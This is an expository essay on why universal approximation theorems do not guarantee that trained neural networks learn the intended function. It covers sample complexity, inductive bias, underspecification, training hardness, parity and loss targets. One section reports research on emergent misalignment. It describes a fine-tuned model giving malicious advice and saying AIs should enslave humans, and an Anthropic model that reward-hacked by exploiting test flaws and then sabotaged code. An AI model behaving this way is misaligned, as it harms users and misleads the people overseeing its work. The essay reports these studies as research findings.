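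The rate depends on what we assume about the target. Hamers and Kohler recall that if we know only that the target has p continuous derivatives, the best possible rate is N^(−2p/(2p+d)). With two derivatives and 20 inputs, halving the error takes 64 times as many examples. If the target is also a sum of functions of one input each, the rate becomes N^(−2p/(2p+1)), and halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many.

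Their theorems cover inputs that take finitely many values. Forty yes-or-no inputs have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. For labels between −1 and 1, their general bound requires about 95 trillion examples to guarantee a mean-square error of 0.04. If the target is additive, about 1.2 billion examples are enough to guarantee the same error for a network with 40 hidden units. They believe that the constants are far too pessimistic, but most of the reduction comes from assuming additivity.

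The right width depends on the target function, so nobody knows it in advance. The usual approach, which Hamers and Kohler also recommend, is to split the data, train networks of several widths on one part, and keep the network with the lowest loss on the other. Similar bounds hold for this procedure.

### Approximation rates that samples cannot reach

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) prove a stronger negative result in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*. They consider the class of functions that ReLU networks approximate at some fast rate as the number of parameters grows. If a method uses only the target's values at N points, its uniform error over the whole class cannot shrink faster than about N^(−1/d), however fast the approximation rate is. This holds even for randomised methods with unlimited computation.

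A small example shows why. Take 20 inputs between 0 and 1, and cut each range in half. This divides the cube into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, so a sample of one million examples leaves some cell empty. Let c be the centre of that cell. The function

max(0, ¼ − |x₁ − c₁| − … − |x₂₀ − c₂₀|)

is a bump of height ¼ that vanishes outside the cell. A ReLU network computes it exactly with 41 hidden units in two layers and no weight above 1 in size. The negative of the bump is equally easy to compute.

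Both functions are zero at every example, so a method that uses only the sample returns the same answer for both, and its uniform error is at least 1/4 on one of them. Choosing each input after seeing the earlier labels does not help, because every label is zero. Dividing each range into four parts shows that guaranteeing a uniform error below 1/8 requires at least 4²⁰ examples, about 1.1 trillion.

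When the inputs are evenly spread, the bump's mean square is about 10⁻²⁸, so the example does not contradict Barron's bound on the mean-square error.

### Inductive bias

Networks that fit the training data perfectly often predict new data well, so the training procedure must favour some fits over others. This preference, called inductive bias, can come from the architecture, the initial weights, the step size, an explicit penalty or the order of the examples.

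The random-label table gives a rough measure of the part due to architecture. With true labels and no explicit regularisation, all four networks fitted all the training images. On new images, the plain networks were right about half the time and Inception 86% of the time. Since the data and the training loss were the same, most of the difference has to come from how each network extends its fit beyond the training images. Convolution suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

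Explicit regularisation seems to matter less. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication of the experiments, describes regularisation as a way of breaking ties in favour of the least complex solution. Turning off both augmentation and weight decay lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.05% to 85.75%, so these two regularisers don't explain most of its performance.

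When several linear models fit the data equally well, gradient descent selects one of them, and which one can depend on where training starts. Suppose the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with label 5. Every w with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. Each gradient step moves w by a multiple of (1, 2), so training that starts at (0, 0) ends at w = (1, 2), the solution of smallest length. Training that starts at (5, 0) stays there because that w already fits. At the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 5.

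With many examples, the same argument gives the shortest weight vector that fits them all. Zhang and colleagues computed this vector directly for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a model that is linear in a large set of fixed features. The model misclassified only 1.2% of test images. Preprocessing reduced the error to 0.6%, although the length of the vector rose from about 220 to 390. A short weight vector is therefore a poor predictor of generalisation, and they call it "only a very small piece" of the explanation.

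Capacity measures don't identify simple functions either. Sutherland points out that if we take a class of classifiers that output 1 or −1 and multiply them all by one fixed function that also outputs 1 or −1, however irregular, the VC dimension stays the same. VC dimension measures how much the functions in a class differ from one another, so it gives no reason to prefer the original class to the new one.

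Recent theory describes several mechanisms but does not cover the networks people actually use. In a July 2026 survey of the field, Zhao warns that theorems about very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training may explain why it converges but not how networks learn features. Bounds that hold uniformly over a class of functions can be correct but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data exactly.

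Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, makes a more specific prediction. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to two rival solutions, u and v. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters after seeing n examples. For large n, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the region around u is approximately

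n (loss of v − loss of u) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n.

The local learning coefficient λ measures a solution's complexity and is lower in broad, flat basins of the loss. Bayesian learning favors solutions with low values of approximately nL + λ log n, where n is the sample size and L is the loss per example. Suppose one solution has a λ lower by 10 than another but a loss higher by 0.001 per example. Bayesian learning then prefers the simpler solution until n reaches about 117,000, even though it fits less well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simpler solution could be one the designers did not intend.

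Their argument also assumes that gradient descent prefers roughly the same solutions as Bayesian learning. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, though they cite experiments in which the theory was a useful guide. Other work they review is consistent with their argument. In deep linear networks, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first, and small language models learn pairs of adjacent words before longer patterns. These findings describe the order in which networks learn, but they don't yet allow anyone to predict what a large trained network will do with an unfamiliar input.

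### Beyond the training inputs

So far, we have assumed that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Even an infinite amount of data does not determine the function outside the region that a theorem or a sample covers.

Let g be any network that stays within a given tolerance of the target on the interval from −1 to 1. Adding a single ReLU unit gives

h(x) = g(x) + c · max(0, x − 2).

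The two networks are identical up to x = 2, and at x = 3 they differ by c, which can be any number. With sigmoid units the agreement is only approximate, but the extra term 1,000 · s(30(x − 2)) is below 10⁻¹⁰ everywhere on the interval and almost exactly 1,000 at x = 3.

The density theorem itself gives a more general construction. Let K be the closed and bounded set of inputs for which we have data, and let K′ be another closed and bounded set disjoint from K. Take a function that equals the target on K and any continuous function on K′. It is continuous on the union of K and K′, so by the theorem some network approximates it there to within any given tolerance. Therefore, for any two continuous functions on K′, there are two networks that both match the target on K within the tolerance but each approximate a different one of those functions on K′, and we can't use the data to choose between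 them.

A mean-square guarantee also allows large errors on rare inputs inside the covered region. If the overall mean-square error is 0.01, the mean-square error on a group of inputs with frequency p can be as high as 0.01/p. For a group that makes up a thousandth of the training distribution, this is 10.

What a trained network does far from its data depends largely on its architecture. ReLU networks of any depth eventually become exactly linear along any straight line away from the origin. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on several nonlinear targets over a bounded range of inputs. Just outside that range, a straight line already explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions along outward directions. They also proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer converge to a linear function along such directions.

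If such a network learns x² on the interval from −1 to 1 and continues along the tangent at x = 1, it predicts 19 at x = 10, where the target is 100. The same linear extrapolation would be correct if the target were linear.

### Training data that fit several functions

Experiments have shown that standard training can leave important behaviour undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test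 images, but their accuracy on artificially corrupted images varied much more. The researchers found similar effects in medical imaging and language processing.

Held-out data from the training distribution cannot reveal such differences. The random seed, rather than anyone's deliberate choice, determines which of the functions is learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of labels. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level and receives a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

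The failure became much less frequent when the coin appeared at random places in a small share of the training levels. That fits the explanation, since the two rules differ on these levels. The remedy is easy in a game with one known ambiguity, but in general the designers would have to think of the unwanted rule before they could collect examples against it.

Researchers have also found a similar effect in large language models, where the behaviour was much further removed from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including malicious advice and the opinion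 that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

The fine-tuning data fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code when asked for code, and a broad one, to behave harmfully in general. Training moved the model partly towards the broad rule. In a control experiment, the answers contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment disappeared. A model can apparently learn quite different general behaviour from nearly identical outputs, depending on their context.

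The 20% figure is not a suitable estimate for ordinary use because the questions were selected. But the effect also occurs with data other than code and in more than one model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sports. They found rates of up to 40%, and some misalignment even in a model with half a billion parameters.

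In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the same group investigated why training favours the broad rule. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other topics. When they continued training without the penalty, the model drifted back to general misalignment. The broad solution also reached a lower loss for a given size of weight change, and random changes to the weights harmed its performance less. This is one of the few cases where researchers have isolated two solutions in a large model and used measurements to explain why training favours one of them. The result resembles the preference for broad basins in singular learning theory, though it doesn't test that theory's formula.

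In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found patterns of activity inside affected models that correspond to a "toxic persona", a kind of character the model had learned from its earlier training on text. Strengthening these patterns made answers more misaligned, and weakening them made answers less so. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. If this account is right, the bias that determined what the fine-tuning data left open came mostly from the earlier training data, and fine-tuning on the 6,000 new examples selected among behaviours the model could already produce.

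*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found the effect in a setting closer to commercial practice. An Anthropic model learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the automatic tests, then behaved worse in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging code. When the training instructions described such exploits as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared.

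## Whether training finds the approximating network

The density theorems show that good weights exist, but not that any algorithm can compute them from the data, or that gradient descent, starting from random weights, reaches them in a reasonable time. Either claim can fail. For some targets, a simple algorithm finds the answer almost instantly while gradient descent makes no progress.

### Worst-case hardness for tiny networks

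Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden step units and one output step unit. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make the network reproduce every label in a given list of labelled examples. An algorithm that always decided this in time polynomial in n would give fast algorithms for many famous problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody has found one.

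The proof translates a puzzle called set splitting into training examples. The puzzle is to divide a set of people into two teams so that no group on a given list falls entirely within one team. Each training example is a string of 0s and 1s with one position per person. The proof labels the all-zero example positive. For each person, it adds a negative example with a 1 only at that person's position. For each group, it adds a positive example with 1s only at the members' positions.

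Suppose two planes separate the points so that every positive point lies on the origin's side of both. Each person's negative point then lies beyond at least one plane, and we assign the person to the team of one such plane. If all the members of a group were on the same team, the sum of their points would also lie beyond that team's plane. But that sum is the group's point, which is positive and so lies on the origin's side of both planes. No group therefore lies within one team, so this division into teams solves the puzzle. Conversely, every solution of the puzzle gives two such planes. Six extra examples rule out the other ways the output unit could combine the two hidden units.

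*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the weights that minimise a single ReLU's squared error on a training set is NP-hard, even approximately. The problem is hard only when no weights fit every label. Otherwise, linear programming finds a perfect fit, because a positive label y requires a·x + b = y and a zero label requires a·x + b ≤ 0. For a sum of two ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists, according to *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020).

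Researchers are still working out which networks are hard to train. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) reports that with only two inputs and two outputs, training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It also cites a polynomial-time algorithm for networks of constant size with one hidden layer and one output. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden units in a ReLU network with two hidden layers is NP-hard, even with a single input.

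These theorems concern the worst data set for a given small network. The examples in Blum and Rivest's proof encode a difficult puzzle, and we have no particular reason to think photographs or medical records do. A larger network can also remove the difficulty. The staircase construction fits any n examples with n units after a single sort, and ordinary training fitted all 50,000 labels in the random-label experiment.

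Blum and Rivest remark that a different network or input encoding may make a hard training problem easy. One of their examples is a network whose output is positive when exactly one of its two hidden step units is on. Training this network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values, but a single step unit can fit the same data if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. Exactly one hidden unit is on when the product of the two units' weighted sums is negative, and that product is a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. With 100 original inputs, the single unit receives about 5,000, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

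Worst-case hardness rules out a training algorithm that is fast and exact for every data set and every small network. It gives little reason to expect training to fail on typical data with a large network. Large networks fit the training sample more easily, but that alone does not make them more accurate on new inputs.

### Accurate networks that no algorithm can compute

An NP-hard problem can still be solvable by a slow algorithm. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2021) describes problems for which accurate networks exist but no algorithm, however slow, can produce them.

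The setting is image reconstruction. A scanner takes m measurements y = Ax of an image x with N pixels. Since m is smaller than N, many images match the measurements. Standard methods choose among them by minimising an expression such as

λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x. The training algorithm has to output a network that maps the measurements to a minimiser. It receives A and the sample measurements as rational approximations, and it can ask for any accuracy it likes.

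For every whole number K of at least 3, there is a class of such problems, all well-conditioned by the standard measures, for which:

- no algorithm can compute a network correct to K digits, and no randomised algorithm can do so with probability above ½;
- some algorithm computes a network correct to K − 1 digits, but every such algorithm may need arbitrarily many training data;
- some algorithm computes a network correct to K − 2 digits from a fixed amount of data.

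The problem of minimising |x₁| + |x₂| subject to x₁ + (1 + δ)x₂ = 1 shows how this can happen. If δ is slightly above zero, the minimiser is close to (0, 1). If δ is slightly below zero, it is (1, 0), and at δ = 0 every point between the two is a minimiser. When δ is zero, an algorithm must eventually stop reading digits of δ and answer. The digits it has read are also consistent with a tiny positive δ and a tiny negative δ, so it gives the same answer for both. That answer is at least 0.7 away from one of the two minimisers. Yet for each δ a correct network exists, namely one that always outputs the right point. Replacing the 1 on the right-hand side with a smaller number shrinks the unavoidable error in proportion, so the failure can start at any chosen digit of the output.

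More computing power does not help, because the algorithm lacks information about its input. According to *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the theorem holds even for machines that can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can. In the paper's numerical example, the researchers trained two kinds of network on 8,000 samples, using a 19-by-20 matrix. For K = 3, the error had to be below 0.001, but the networks ended at 0.0030 and 0.0026. Supplying the data to more digits made no difference.

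In *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of slides on this work, Colbrook concludes that existence theorems "may have little to do with" the networks produced in practice. The theorem supports this for the classes it constructs but does not show how common such classes are. The same paper also proves a positive result under conditions typical of magnetic resonance imaging. The main condition is, roughly, that clearly different sparse images never give nearly the same measurements. Under these conditions, an algorithm computes stable networks whose error falls exponentially with the number of layers, down to a floor set by the measurement noise and how far the image is from sparse.

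*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that, for a certain shallow architecture, no algorithm can compute loss-minimising weights to any desired accuracy for every data set. This is less serious for users, because very different weights can give nearly the same function, and the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that approximates the function.

### Parity and the information in the gradient

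Gradient descent and other algorithms differ especially clearly on parity functions. The input is a list of d bits. The label is 1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an even number of 1s and −1 if it contains an odd number.

A small network computes this exactly. If z is the number of 1s in the subset, the function

1 − 2 s(z) + 4 s(z − 1) − 4 s(z − 2) + …

with s the ReLU zigzags between 1 and −1 and uses one hidden unit per position in the subset, so 40 units are enough for 40 bits. Little data is needed either. Each example gives one linear equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, for which positions belong to the subset. Fifty random examples determine a subset of 40 positions with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, finds it in well under a second.

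Gradient descent can fail to find an approximating network even when one exists. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10d units on random parities on d-bit inputs. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

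The gradient explains why. As with the tent map, the target h affects the slope of the expected loss ½(g − h)² in a parameter θ only through the average of h · ∂g/∂θ, where g is the network's output. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero. The 2ᵈ parities therefore behave like perpendicular directions of length one, and the squares of a function's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most the function's own mean square. Let G² be the total mean square of the derivatives ∂g/∂θ over all parameters. Summed over all 2ᵈ possible targets, the squared size of the target-dependent part of the gradient is at most G², so its average over targets is at most

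G² / 2ᵈ.

For d = 40 this is about 10⁻¹² G², so the target-dependent part is typically about a millionth of G. Training has to estimate that part from a batch of B examples, with sampling noise of around G/√B. The noise shrinks to the size of the target-dependent part only when B reaches about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, which is the number of possible inputs.

The bound holds at any fixed setting of the weights and for every architecture, so adding units or layers doesn't help unless it makes G enormous. The gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the right one, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the failure does not seem to come from bad local minima.

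The bound alone doesn't prove that every gradient method fails. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the exact gradients on individual examples, since those depend on the labels. Formal proofs of failure assume that the gradients are slightly imprecise. In the version that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite, training needs exponentially many steps when each gradient has an arbitrary error far below machine precision. The proofs also assume that the network's designers don't know the subset, because otherwise they could build it into the weights.

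Parities of smaller subsets are easier to learn. If the target depends on only three of 50 bits, there are 19,600 candidates instead of 2⁵⁰. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) found that various standard networks learn such sparse parities. The number of training steps grows roughly as a power of the number of inputs n, with an exponent proportional to the subset size k. This is close to the known lower limit for methods that work with approximate averages. The loss stays flat for most of training and then drops abruptly.

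Barak and colleagues show that training makes steady progress toward the subset, rather than finding it by random search, although the loss does not reveal this progress. The mechanism can be seen in a simple case with k = 2 and a ReLU unit with 51 equal input weights. If the bits are coded as 1 and −1, the target is the product of the k relevant inputs. The target-dependent slope for the weight on input xᵢ is then proportional to the average of the target times xᵢ, counting examples that leave the unit off as zero. If xᵢ is relevant, the target times xᵢ is just the other relevant input, and the average is about 0.056. If xᵢ is irrelevant, the product contains three different inputs, and the average is about 0.001 in size. The two relevant weights therefore move about 49 times as far as each of the others. With k = 4, the signal for a relevant weight is only about 0.001, so detecting it takes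 far more data.

### Transformers and intermediate steps

Parity is also the most sensitive function of its bits, because flipping any relevant bit changes the answer. Transformers have trouble learning sensitive functions, but older recurrent networks, which read their input one token at a time, do not. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that limits on what transformers can express do not explain this difficulty. Some earlier bounds even implied that transformers should struggle to recognise whether a string begins with a 1, a task they learn well.

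Their explanation is that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function, but on long inputs a tiny change to its parameters tends to produce a much less sensitive one. Such solutions are isolated in parameter space, and the loss rises very steeply around them. If training favours broad basins, as singular learning theory suggests, it would rarely end at one of these solutions.

Changing the supervision can remove the difficulty even if the architecture stays the same. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analyse a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate results before its answer. For example, it can compute the parity of 16 bits in 15 steps that each combine two values. Kim and Suzuki prove that without supervision of these steps, gradient methods with finite precision need many iterations. They then include the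 intermediate parities in the loss and use teacher forcing, so each step in training receives the correct earlier results rather than the model's own. With these changes, the transformer learns the parity in a single gradient update. It also learns efficiently without teacher forcing if it uses additional data to check its intermediate steps.

The improvement is plausible because each supervised step has far fewer candidates than the full problem. There are about 63 billion ways to choose 16 positions out of 40. Each supervised step only requires choosing which two values to combine from the 40 inputs and at most 14 earlier results, so there are at most 1,431 possible pairs.

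Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw a similar effect with images in 2017. Each example consisted of k small pictures of a line sloping up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. Networks that also received the slope of each picture as a label learned much faster than networks trained on the final label alone. The first group trained for 2,500 steps and the second for 20,000. The first group's advantage grew rapidly with k, until the networks without the extra labels made no visible progress.

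In the parity task, whoever writes the intermediate labels must already know the subset, so the labels supply the information the gradient lacked. Language models get some of their intermediate steps from human text, but for a new problem, there may be nobody who knows the right decomposition. Writing out steps also increases a transformer's expressive power. As Halverson explains, a transformer of fixed depth performs a fixed number of serial steps in each pass, and it can perform more by reading back the tokens it has written.

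### Very wide networks

Extra units can also make training easier. A deep network can compute the Boolean inner product exactly with few units. In experiments, *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* found that a network with only those units was hard to train, and that adding a few more, mainly in the first hidden layer, helped. The best-known convergence proofs use far more extra units, letting the width grow very large.

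Let r be the list of errors on the N training examples, and take the loss to be half the sum of their squares. With very small gradient steps, the errors change at the rate

dr/dt = −H r.

Entry (i, j) of the matrix H is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at xᵢ and at xⱼ with respect to all parameters. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some λ > 0, the training loss at time t is at most e^(−2λt) times its starting value, so it tends to zero.

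Large width keeps H nearly constant during training. Suppose the network has n hidden units and the sum of their outputs is divided by √n. Each parameter then has to move by only about 1/√n to change the network's output by about 1, because the n small effects add up. As n grows, each unit changes less during training, and so does H. In the limit of infinite width, H is called the neural tangent kernel, and training becomes linear regression on fixed features, which has no bad local minima. Na and Yang (2026) note in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* that most convergence research has this form, with results that hold with high probability under assumptions about the width and the training data.

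A network covered by this guarantee loses the advantage over fixed basis functions that Barron proved. The guarantee also concerns only the training loss, which can fall to zero without the network learning the target, as happens with parity. Apart from its starting function, the trained network is a weighted sum of N fixed functions, one for each training example. These span at most N dimensions, so averaged over the 2ᵈ perpendicular parities, they capture at most a share N/2ᵈ of the target's mean square. With a million examples of 40 bits, this share is less than a millionth, so the network converges to a perfect fit on its examples but does no better than guessing on new ones.

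Mean-field theory uses a different scaling, in which the units do move, and tracks how the distribution of their parameters changes during training. Chi (2025), in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, credits both theories with real progress but argues that their assumption of extreme or infinite width limits what they imply about networks of moderate width.

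### Low frequencies first

The matrix H also determines which parts of a target the network learns first. An error pattern that is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so patterns with large eigenvalues disappear quickly. For some architectures, these are the smooth, slowly varying patterns. *Spectral methods* (2026) offers this as an explanation of "spectral bias", the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies before high ones.

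*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) showed that networks trained on a sum of ten waves fitted the lower frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Small random changes to the trained parameters also damaged the high frequencies more than the low ones. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time proportional to the square of the frequency, so a wave of frequency 10 takes 100 times as long to learn as one of frequency 1. The same paper finds that some earlier convergence proofs used networks without biases, which cannot represent odd frequencies and so cannot learn certain simple functions however much data they have.

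Whether this preference helps depends on the target. If the labels are a smooth function plus noise, the network learns the smooth part first. If the target itself varies rapidly, training may stop long before the network learns the variation. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, developed ways to measure the frequency of the functions that modern image classifiers learn and found spectral bias on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class. So a general preference for low frequencies does not fully describe what makes a classifier good.

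### Training time in high dimension

Na and Yang prove that training time can suffer from the curse of dimensionality even when the target is fairly smooth. Their theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over the unit cube in d dimensions. They study mean-field gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. For any number of derivatives r below d/2, there is a target with r continuous derivatives for which the mean-square error cannot keep falling faster than

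t^(−4r/(d − 2r)),

where t is the training time. With r = 2 and 20 inputs, the exponent is −½, so at this rate halving the error takes four times as long. With 100 inputs it is −1/12, and halving the error takes 4,096 times as long. The result holds for every width, including infinite width, and for every sample size.

The proof combines a limit on approximation with a limit on how fast parameters can grow. Networks whose Barron norm is at most κ cannot in general approximate such targets with a root-mean-square error that falls faster than κ^(−2r/(d − 2r)). During gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the mean squared speed of the parameters. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the total of that squared speed over time is limited. The mean squared distance the parameters travel therefore grows at most in proportion to t, and so does the Barron norm. Putting κ = t in the approximation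 limit and squaring gives the stated rate.

The hard targets thus lie outside Barron space, so even the best network for approximating them must have very large weights. The theorem shows that training takes a long time to build up those weights. It does not apply to functions with more than d/2 + 1 derivatives, which belong to Barron space for ReLU units, but it also does not show that training finds those functions quickly. Barron knew of no efficient algorithm that provably finds them.

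### Networks built to be trained

The results so far mostly concern gradient descent from random starting weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, study what it can learn from the best possible starting weights. They show that if some algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then there is a polynomial-size network, with particular starting weights, that reaches almost the same accuracy after polynomially many steps of stochastic gradient descent.

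The starting weights do not depend on which function in the class is the target. If they did, the theorem would be trivial, because the designer could start with a network that already computes the target. The network emulates the learning algorithm, with the gradient updates carrying out the algorithm's computation as the examples arrive. For parities, the network can emulate an algorithm that solves the linear equations, so stochastic gradient descent learns parities efficiently, even with moderate noise in the gradients.

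The method has to process one example at a time. With large batches, Abbe and Sandon prove that the share of wrong answers on new inputs is at least

½ − (J/σ) (1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here m is the batch size, σ is the amount of noise added to the gradients, and J measures how far the gradients would move the network if the labels were random. The cross-predictability C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which is 2⁻ᵈ for parities of d bits. With 40 bits and the full gradient (m infinite), the last factor is about 0.001, so the network can barely beat guessing unless J/σ is in the hundreds. With m = 1, the factor is slightly above 1, and the bound no longer rules out perfect accuracy once J/σ reaches ½.

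Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be no obvious practical reason to run a known learning algorithm inside a neural network. Their theorem is useful because it rules out any general proof that "deep learning" cannot learn some efficiently learnable class, so a proof of failure needs some assumption about the starting weights, the noise or the batch size. They conjecture that training from random starting weights fails whenever the target is almost uncorrelated with the function a typical untrained network computes.

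Other researchers change the training procedure so they can prove both approximation and convergence. Greedy methods, which add one hidden unit at a time, have good approximation guarantees, but according to Chi they either leave open how to find each unit or need an impractically long search. Chi's model, o1Neuro, uses step units with at most two nonzero input weights each. With 20 inputs, seven hidden layers are enough for it to approximate any measurable function. Training repeatedly draws random candidates for each unit and replaces the current unit only if a candidate fits the remaining errors better. After enough rounds, this procedure reaches what Chi defines as an optimal model for the sample, with probability approaching one.

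On several benchmark data sets with 10,000 examples, o1Neuro predicted better than random forests and XGBoost, two strong methods based on decision trees. This is encouraging for tabular data, but the convergence theorem requires "sufficiently many" rounds without specifying a number. Chi gives a reasonable limit on the number of rounds for an example in which the labels follow a linear model, but a neural network is hardly needed in that case.

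## Which function the loss and the labels specify

If a network has enough units, the sample is large enough and the optimiser reaches the best fit, the trained network computes something very close to the training target. Whether it is useful then depends on how close that target is to the function its designers wanted.

The list of causes that Hornik and colleagues gave in 1989 leaves no room for such a gap. Any failure, they wrote, "must arise from" inadequate learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. (In their introduction they put it more mildly, and wrote that failures "can be attributed to" these causes.)

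A faulty thermometer refutes the strict version. Suppose an engineer trains a network to convert a sensor's voltage into a temperature, and the thermometer that supplies the labels always reads two degrees too high. Each voltage has one label, so the relationship is deterministic. The network has enough units and learns to match the label at every possible voltage. Every answer is still two degrees too high, even though none of the three causes is present.

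The claim is correct if "success" means success at predicting the labels, but then it no longer covers most of what people mean by a failure in an application. People worried about this difference before the theorem was proved. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. They point out that developers today mostly specify that purpose indirectly, by shaping the training data.

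### Training targets for three loss functions

The labels don't determine the training target alone, because different losses pick out different features of the same labels.

Take the squared loss first. Fix an input x, and let m be the average of all the labels that the source could produce for x. For any prediction g and label y,

(g − y)² = (g − m)² + 2(g − m)(m − y) + (m − y)².

Now average over the labels. Since m − y averages to zero, the middle term disappears, which leaves

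average of (g − y)² = (g − m)² + variance of the labels at x.

The prediction affects only the first term, which is smallest at g = m. The training target t(x) is therefore the conditional mean, the average label given the input. After averaging over inputs as well, the expected loss of any function g is ‖g − t‖² plus a constant that no network can reduce.

The absolute loss, |g − y|, is instead lowest on average when g is the median of the labels. A small increase in g raises the loss for every label below g and lowers it at the same rate for every label above. The average loss therefore falls as g rises, as long as more than half of the labels lie above g.

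Classifiers usually output a probability qₖ for each class k, and the standard loss for them is cross-entropy, −log q for the class that the label names. If a share pₖ of the labels at x name class k, the average loss is

−Σ pₖ log qₖ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ + Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is never negative, because log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, and so

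Σ pₖ log(qₖ/pₖ) ≤ Σ (qₖ − pₖ) = 0,

with equality only when every qₖ equals pₖ. The training target is the set of conditional probabilities of the labels. Language models use this loss to predict the next token, so their training target is the distribution of continuations in the training text.

The choice of loss can greatly change what a network should predict. Suppose 60% of deliveries for a certain kind of order take two days and 40% take twelve. A network trained with squared loss should predict the mean, six days, although no delivery takes six days. With absolute loss, it should predict the median, two days. With cross-entropy over the two outcomes, it should output the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A customer deciding whether to stay at home on the second day needs the probabilities, while a company adding up its total delivery time needs the mean.

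How often an input occurs does not affect these targets, provided it occurs at all. When the network class is too small to contain the target, however, input frequency affects which function in the class comes closest.

### Why a larger network keeps the target error

Let pₙ be the function nearest to t among networks of width n, and let f be the intended function. Density means that ‖pₙ − t‖ tends to zero as n grows. The triangle inequality, used in both directions, gives

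‖t − f‖ − ‖pₙ − t‖ ≤ ‖pₙ − f‖ ≤ ‖t − f‖ + ‖pₙ − t‖.

Both outer expressions tend to ‖t − f‖, so the middle one does too. As a universal class grows, the distance from its best fit to the intended function therefore approaches the target error. This error is zero only if the labels and the loss specify the intended function.

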